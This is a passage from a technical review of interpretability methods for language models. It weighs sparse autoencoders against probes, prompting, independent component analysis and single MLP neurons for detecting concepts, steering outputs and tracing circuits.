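The SAE failed to capture some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction performed worse than one trained on the original activation, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 on new kinds. Further training of the SAE on chat data reduced the loss on new kinds of prompt to 0.039 and closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the probe trained on the original activation.

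With a score of 0.999 to beat, SAEs could only tie or lose in this experiment. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case it would be hard to detect even with a perfect dictionary. The researchers gave more weight to the overall pattern that SAEs rarely beat good baselines convincingly. They made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of their tools.

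### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting and steering towards 500 concepts. In a steering test, the model might receive the question "Where should I visit today?" and have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its answer. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the score is the harmonic mean:

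score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore scores zero.

Peng and colleagues report that asking the model to include a concept worked better than SAE steering, as did fine-tuning the model on examples. Four methods, including prompting and logistic regression, also beat SAEs at detecting concepts. Prompting's success at steering is unsurprising because developers train chat models to follow this kind of instruction. It would be a less natural alternative to SAEs if the aim were to change a behaviour that the model hides or that nobody can describe.

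Comparing SAEs with another activation method avoids this objection. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B towards answering in a chosen language. Adding the difference between the mean activations for two sets of text scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the equivalent method with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

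Steering performance depends heavily on how researchers choose the latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and describe latents, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on AxBench. Many dictionaries evidently contain latents that steer well. But if finding them requires labelled examples of the concept, the SAE loses much of its appeal as an unsupervised method, because researchers could use the same examples to train a steering direction directly.

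### Finding concepts nobody listed

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from tasks that don't suit SAEs. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept, and the method has to detect it or use it to change the model's output. An SAE's advantage, they argue, is that it supplies candidate concepts when the researcher doesn't know which one to look for.

Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues on which properties of headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models and prompting a language model, and people rated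 its hypotheses as more helpful.

Latents also don't have to be accurate for this use. Once a latent has led researchers to consider "protests", they can label headlines for protests directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The latent could therefore still be useful even if it missed a third of such headlines, which would make it a bad detector.

The other main example is Lindsey and colleagues' study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. Nobody would have known to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

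The headline study is the better evidence for SAEs in particular because it includes rival methods. The rhyming study shows that a dictionary can lead to a real discovery, but not that other tools would have missed it. (It also used a relative of the transcoder instead of a standard SAE.)

Comparing latents with ordinary probes also matters when looking for errors in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They doubt they would have caught this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But when they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have revealed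 the same problem.

They had a more favourable result with a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent disagreed with many of the labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences, but the single latent classified them considerably more accurately, probably because logistic regression fitted to wrong labels learns some of the errors.

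The division between known and unknown concepts fits most of these results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them and don't treat it as a strict rule. The division also doesn't solve the problems with dictionaries. If a concept has no latent of its own, searching the latents won't reveal it, and the researcher can't tell that it's missing.

### Do interpretable latents steer better?

We might expect a latent with an accurate description to be useful for steering too. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this by training 90 SAEs, with five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They scored each SAE on interpretability using SAEBench's method and on steering using AxBench's.

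Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings of SAEs agree. Without ties, it is the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The SAE with the higher interpretability score therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with τ = 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and indistinguishable from zero at an L0 of 160 or more. Each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, so the individual figures are rough.

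Even the modest overall correlation between the two scores may come partly from the design of the test, which used each latent's description as its steering target. Steering with a wrongly described latent would produce the wrong concept and score badly, even if the latent had a strong and consistent effect on the text.

The researchers suspected that latents with little effect on the output were obscuring a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering, so they selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. But among the selected latents, interpretability no longer correlated with steering scores. So a researcher choosing latents to steer a model should measure their effect on the output rather than rely on their interpretability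 scores.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why observation alone can be such a poor guide. Researchers often find latents by how their activity varies with some behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. Suppose that a model's output is

F = x₁ + c x₂

and that x₂ is zero on every prompt in the dataset. The recorded activations and outputs are the same whatever the value of *c*, so no statistic calculated from them can reveal it. But an edit that adds 1 to x₂ changes the output by *c*, which could be large, zero or negative.

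The gradient of the output, ∇F, does reveal *c*, and researchers can compute it for each prompt with one backward pass through the model. For an edit Δ(x), the predicted average effect is

E[Δ(x) · ∇F(x)]

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results. The authors picked this example after seeing their results, but across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Linear probes predicted this correctly in only 17–35%.

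The probes probably did worse than chance because they read only the final token. If a latent fires earlier in the sentence but not at the end, the probe predicts no change, which can't match the sign of a real effect. A probe that read every position might do better. The gradient describes the effect of a small edit, so it becomes less reliable as the edit grows.

A latent's connections to later latents can also hint at what it does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two latents that both fired on "green" and directly raised the probability of similar words. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Inhibiting the first latent changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second did not change it. The second latent fed mostly into later latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer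 for the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, in each of which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, with 0 meaning that it always put the right one first and 0.5 the average expected from guessing:

| Information about each latent | Average normalised rank |
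|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus its strongest later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual information, Claude did barely better than chance. The team had chosen groups whose members looked alike, so activating text is normally more informative than this result suggests. Adding information about connections helped, but even the best result was far from reliable, and the test covered only ten groups. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

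### When an edit works for the wrong reason

Editing a latent can change the output exactly as the latent's description predicts, even if the model doesn't normally use that latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues.

Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 when a sentence is positive and −1 when it is negative, but no later part of the model uses it. Changing the second entry would strongly affect the output, but it is always 0 on real text. The model computes its answer in some other way. The activation's projection onto the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 is 0.71 on positive sentences and −0.71 on negative ones, so d looks like a sentiment direction.

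To test it, the researcher takes a positive sentence, with activation (1, 0), and replaces its reading along d with the one from a negative sentence. This subtracts 1.41 × d, or (1, 1), and gives (0, −1). The −1 in the second entry makes the output more negative. The edit works only by moving information from an entry that doesn't affect the output into one that was inactive, and no real sentence changes the output this way.

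Adding the reconstruction error back wouldn't prevent this, because the direction of the edit causes the problem. It helps to use activation strengths that the latent reaches on real text and to check that equally large edits in other directions don't have the same effect. Researchers can also trace the later latents that are supposed to carry the effect and test whether they respond as predicted, both after the edit and on ordinary text.

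The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model computes the same thing in two ways, switching off a latent it uses may change nothing, because the other computation still produces the answer.

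## Comparison with independent components and single neurons

Training dictionaries for every layer of a model takes a lot of data, storage and compute. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope used 4–16 billion tokens per SAE, about 20 pebibytes of stored activations and more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Independent component analysis (ICA), a much older statistical method, can find directions in a layer from a million activations, and the neurons in an MLP need no fitting. Early comparisons favoured trained dictionaries over both, but several studies from 2026 suggest that the gap is smaller than it first appeared.

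### How ICA chooses directions

ICA first subtracts the mean activation. It then whitens the data, rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Finally, it rotates the axes until the distribution of values along them is as far from a Gaussian (a bell curve) as possible.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions by variance alone. It takes the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. After whitening, activations vary equally in all directions, so PCA cannot rank them. ICA instead chooses directions by the shape of the distribution of activations along them.

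One measure of shape is excess kurtosis. For readings *z* with mean z̄, it is

κ = E[(z − z̄)⁴] / (E[(z − z̄)²])² − 3

A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. Activations along a selective direction are close to zero on most tokens and very high on a few, so their distribution has a heavy tail, and the fourth power in kurtosis gives those few tokens most of the weight. A feature with strength 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

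Mixing features lowers this number. Take two independent features of this kind after whitening, and a direction at an angle θ from the first towards the second. Its excess kurtosis is 95(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is 95 along either feature but only 47.5 halfway between them. A random direction through 768 such features would score about 0.4. A search for non-Gaussian directions therefore ends at the individual features, provided that they are rare, independent and no more numerous than the dimensions. (Liu and Han's algorithm, FastICA, optimises a related function that extreme readings influence less, and they use kurtosis to describe the result.)

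Independent component analysis (ICA) returns at most *d* components from *d*-dimensional activations, however much data it is given. For GPT-2 small, the limit is 768 per layer, or 1,536 if the positive and negative sides of each component are counted separately. In the synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, ICA could have found at most 100 of them. Its components are also uncorrelated by construction, although many features in text tend to occur together.

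The usual curve of reconstruction against L0 is of little use for evaluating ICA. A full set of *d* components is another set of axes, so it exactly reconstructs the activations it was fitted to, but nearly every component has a nonzero score on every token.

### Making ICA work on language models

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents had better automated interpretability scores than ICA components, principal components, neurons and random directions. Liu and Han argue that this and other early work underestimated ICA, partly because the 2023 ICA baseline used a standard implementation that often fails on language model activations.

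FastICA adjusts its components repeatedly until they stop changing. The standard rule accepts a fit only when every component has settled, so a few components that keep oscillating can cause the fit for a whole layer to be rejected. A few tokens with extremely large activations also distort the whitening step.

Liu and Han made three changes. They divided each activation by its length, which reduces the influence of the extreme tokens. If the strict rule failed, they accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, and flagged the rest as unstable. If that failed too, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16. With a million activations per layer, the first two changes had this effect on GPT-2 small:

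| Procedure | Layers accepted, out of 12 | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, strict rule | 2 | 3,492 |
| Normalised activations, strict rule | 8 | 3,107 |
| Normalised activations, 95% rule as fallback | 10 | 2,741 |

The same fitting method gave a full set of components in many layers of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, but half or less in some, so the number of components found can be well below the limit.

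In all three models, ICA components had much higher excess kurtosis than SAE decoder directions, and random directions were close to Gaussian. The ICA result mostly confirms that the fit worked, since ICA is designed to find such directions. SAEs are not trained to maximise kurtosis, so their result suggests that the two methods find some of the same structure.

A drawback of preferring high kurtosis is that it partly favors simple, local patterns, the kind that SAEs find even in random transformers. To measure how much text a component needs, Liu and Han started with a single token and added the text before it, one token at a time, until the component was among the 15 strongest with its original sign. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component that needs only a word or short phrase is easy to describe from its top examples,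 which could explain why Cunningham and colleagues found that latents with higher kurtosis had better interpretability scores.

### Labelling 150 components

Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 converged components from each model to check whether people could interpret them. Expert annotators looked at the examples that activated each component most strongly, proposed a label, wrote prompts that should and shouldn't activate the component, and revised the label until it fit the results. They labelled only the side, positive or negative, with the strongest example.

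| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The annotators classed 54 components as responding mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others responded to broader patterns. For example, a GPT-2 small component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

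A second expert then wrote new matched prompts for each of the 127 high-confidence labels and scored how well the results supported the label. The expert rated 121 labels as supported and 6 as partly supported, and rejected none. Near misses like the dinner sentence are a harder test than top examples alone. However, the expert knew each label while writing its prompts, whereas Jermyn's 2023 ratings of latents and neurons were blind.

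A bigger weakness is that the audit covered only ICA components. The same people didn't label SAE latents or random directions under the same protocol, so we can't tell from the 85% success rate whether ICA components are as interpretable as SAE latents, or how much of the rate comes from the protocol. Annotators who can keep revising a label may find one that fits almost anything. Random directions would probably have done worse, since only about 30% of latents with a frozen random encoder scored well in the automated test by Korznikov and colleagues, but that was a different test on a different kind of unit.

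The results of Cunningham and colleagues (2023) and Liu and Han don't contradict each other. The first paper ranked the methods using a weak version of ICA, while the second improved ICA but didn't repeat the ranking. Whether SAE latents would still be more interpretable than components from the improved ICA is an open question.

### ICA against SAEs and PCA

Liu and Han compared the methods directly on two SAEBench tests, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), using two layers from each model. Because scores on a component can be negative, they split each component into two nonnegative halves, either of which the probe could use.

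On sparse probing, ICA was competitive with public SAEs for all three models and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, another method that needs little training. Small Matryoshka dictionaries did worse than ICA on the one Gemma layer where they were tested, so ICA's small dictionary alone doesn't explain its performance.

Part of a large dictionary's probing score comes from having many candidates to choose from. On Gemma 2 2B, ICA had at most 4,608 component halves while the SAE had about 16,000 latents, so selection contributes less to ICA's score. PCA has the same limit on the number of components as ICA, so its lower score is good evidence that non-Gaussianity is more useful than variance for finding labelled concepts.

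On TPP, ICA did better than the SAEs when the test switched off a small or moderate number of units, but the SAEs matched or beat it when the test switched off many. Liu and Han themselves cite Chanin's evidence against TPP, so this result is weaker evidence.

The two methods find partly the same directions. For each component, the researchers found the most similar SAE decoder direction in the same layer. Most similarities were moderate. Among the audited components, each model's median was between 0.42 and 0.44, and the highest similarity was 0.75. The lowest in GPT-2 small was 0.10, no higher than would be expected from the closest of tens of thousands of random directions.

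A component and its closest SAE latent can behave similarly even when their similarity is only moderate. One GPT-2 component labelled "after" had a similarity of 0.44 to its closest latent, but that latent was the most active one on the component's strongest example. For the components with the lowest similarity, the closest latents didn't fire on the components' strongest examples. ICA may therefore find some directions that these SAEs miss, though nobody has shown that the model uses those directions.

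The methods also differ in how long their units stay active. In a sentence about a trip to the bank, SAE latents mostly peaked at single tokens, while an ICA component for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han recommend using ICA for a first look at a layer, to help decide where an SAE is worth training. Their recommendation fits the evidence, since ICA takes little compute and finds usable directions, but can't supply the thousands of rare concepts that a large dictionary can.

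### Where to look for neurons

Many current models use a gated MLP, which differs slightly from the kind described earlier. Each neuron takes two readings of the activation x, a gate reading g and an "up" reading u, and computes

a = σ(g) u

The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector to the residual stream. With the usual choice of σ, this is close to gu when the gate is wide open, and

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

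A large positive value requires a large u + g, and a large negative value requires a large difference between u and g. Positive and negative values therefore correspond to different input directions, and they add opposite vectors to the output. Recent studies treat them as separate units, called poles. Combining the poles makes a neuron look more polysemantic than either pole is.

Researchers also have to choose between the MLP's neurons and its output. The output has as many coordinates as the residual stream, and here too a single coordinate has no special status. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work on circuits (small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour) used these output coordinates as the baseline for comparison with SAEs.

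They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The model's performance is *m*, its score for the right form of the verb minus its score for the wrong one. If C is the circuit, ∅ means that every unit in the comparison is set to its average value, and M is the intact model, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

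Here m(C) is the performance when only the circuit's units keep their real values and all others are replaced by their averages. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units averaged and all others unchanged, so its ideal value is 0. If the intact model scores 4, the fully averaged one 0 and the circuit alone 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95.

Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents when Arora and colleagues ranked the units with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. They then switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as SAEs trained on the MLP's output.

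This is a strong result for tracing circuits, partly because the final test runs on the original model and using neurons leaves no reconstruction error. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with simple sentences, and the units in a small circuit don't have to be interpretable. A neuron could matter for verb agreement and also do something unrelated elsewhere. The researchers did find groups of neurons with recognisable roles in a second task, which required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and steering these groups changed the model's answer.

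### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, a trained dictionary may partly be relearning them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for latents whose encoder row and decoder direction both match the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7.

In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like latents made up from 5.9% of the dictionary for the smallest model to 37.1% for the largest, but accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all latent activations. They were rare in early layers. They fired only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, usually on tokens where the neuron was strongly active, so the transcoder had in effect learned the same neurons with higher thresholds.

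These neuron-like latents were also the most likely to recur when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a different seed. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on Gemma 3 4B, 8,100 were neuron-like, and 7,600 of those (94%) had a close match in the other run. Only about 9% of the remaining latents did. This difference could explain part of the instability between seeds, at least for transcoders.

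In a dictionary of a million latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 22,000 recurred across runs, and 11,500 of those didn't match a neuron. These counts don't support their claim that only neuron-like latents recur, at least for large dictionaries. Some stable structure therefore seems to exist beyond single neurons, though it makes up only about 1% of this dictionary.

They also set all but the MLP's strongest neurons to zero and trained a linear correction on the result. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP's output worse, so some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently has little effect on predictions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve predictions, while transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the output.

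Transcoders still had advantages:

- **Rare, specific concepts.** The team looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases. Probes on neurons did very well, with an average AUC of 0.988, but the top example for the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase. For the transcoder it did in 75.6% of cases. (On the 113 ordinary probing tasks, neurons matched or beat transcoders in every model tested.)
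- **Weaker activations.** Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents from their strongest examples, but clearly harder when the examples came from the whole range.
- **Early layers.** Few latents there match a neuron, possibly because early neurons are more polysemantic.

The phrase test also shows that a probe can reach almost perfect accuracy with units that don't represent the concept. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons and did better on phrases. In Gemma 4 26B, 20.1% of the phrases had a match.

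### How many neurons have one job?

OpenAI's 2023 project on automated neuron descriptions, which Nick Cammarata helped start, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued against the view that few neurons are interpretable. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% were not yet understood.

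The proposed explanation for most of the remaining mixtures is that a neuron starts with one meaning and extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the triggers look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron. Cammarata gives a similar account of the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the neuron is now thought to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share.

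Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and changes with how far down the range of activations one looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one topic or three. A rater who accepts the growth story will also tend to count "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job, while someone who wants to predict when the neuron fires has to remember both. Jermyn's ratings gave the median neuron a score of 0, but they used a one-layer model and sampled the whole range of activations, so they may conflict with the new estimate less than they appear to.

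The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) gives more detail on methods. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by the circuits that caused and used them. They found that most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

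Given one of these descriptions, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because a description that is too broad can still pass. Two other tests were harder. In one, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. In the other, the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Both tests concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

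In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

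A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows how studying inputs alone can mislead. It fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the Gospels, the fourth of which is John's, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron seems polysemantic from these topics alone, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

However, the 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. It counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same time, so a neuron that added one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others could still count as having a single concept. The two figures shouldn't be read as independent estimates of the same thing.

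In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. SAE probes had also performed worse than ordinary classifiers, so for detection, labelled data seems to matter more than the choice between latents and neurons.

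### How many neurons a token needs

Interpretable units are less useful if thousands of them matter at once. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They did not change the additional expert that runs on every token.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, counting the always-active expert raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% with a better way of choosing which neurons to keep.

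In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, while SAEs and transcoders typically use 20 to 200 latents. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a dictionary that sparse usually damages predictions by more than 2.9%. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons can be enough to explain one choice between "is" and "are", but a model may still need thousands per layer to predict ordinary text.

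inneratom-ai also suggests that experts can make neurons look cleaner than they are. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few experts, so a neuron may see only certain kinds of token. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. The post doesn't test this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

Outside experts were divided on Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Hilton could be right even if most neurons turn out to have a single function, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how a million of them work together.

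### What is left of superposition

Superposition seemed necessary because neurons were observed to be polysemantic. That argument is much weaker if most neurons have one main function. Cammarata adds evidence from vision models. When the architecture of InceptionV1 was changed but its size and training data were kept the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as all cars, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict more neurons that combine unrelated concepts when a network has too few neurons.

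This is evidence about neurons, but superposition is a broader claim, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. It can be true of the residual stream even if it is false of the MLP's neurons.

Clean neurons may make superposition in the residual stream more likely. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If most of those neurons represent different things, their output directions have to overlap. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons from all 32 layers share these 4,096 dimensions, although many of them may write the same concept.

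Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition in both would create too much interference and the residual stream has much more need for compression. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, however, still describe neurons as polysemantic. They add that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the low-dimensional residual stream, so two features that never occur together in real text could still have a strong connection in the weights.

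MLP neurons also don't cover everything in the residual stream, because token embeddings and attention outputs contribute to it too. Studying what attention has moved to a token, or what an activation contains as a whole, therefore requires another way to choose directions. ICA can find up to *d* directions per layer. If the residual stream holds more features than that, finding them all requires an overcomplete method such as an SAE.
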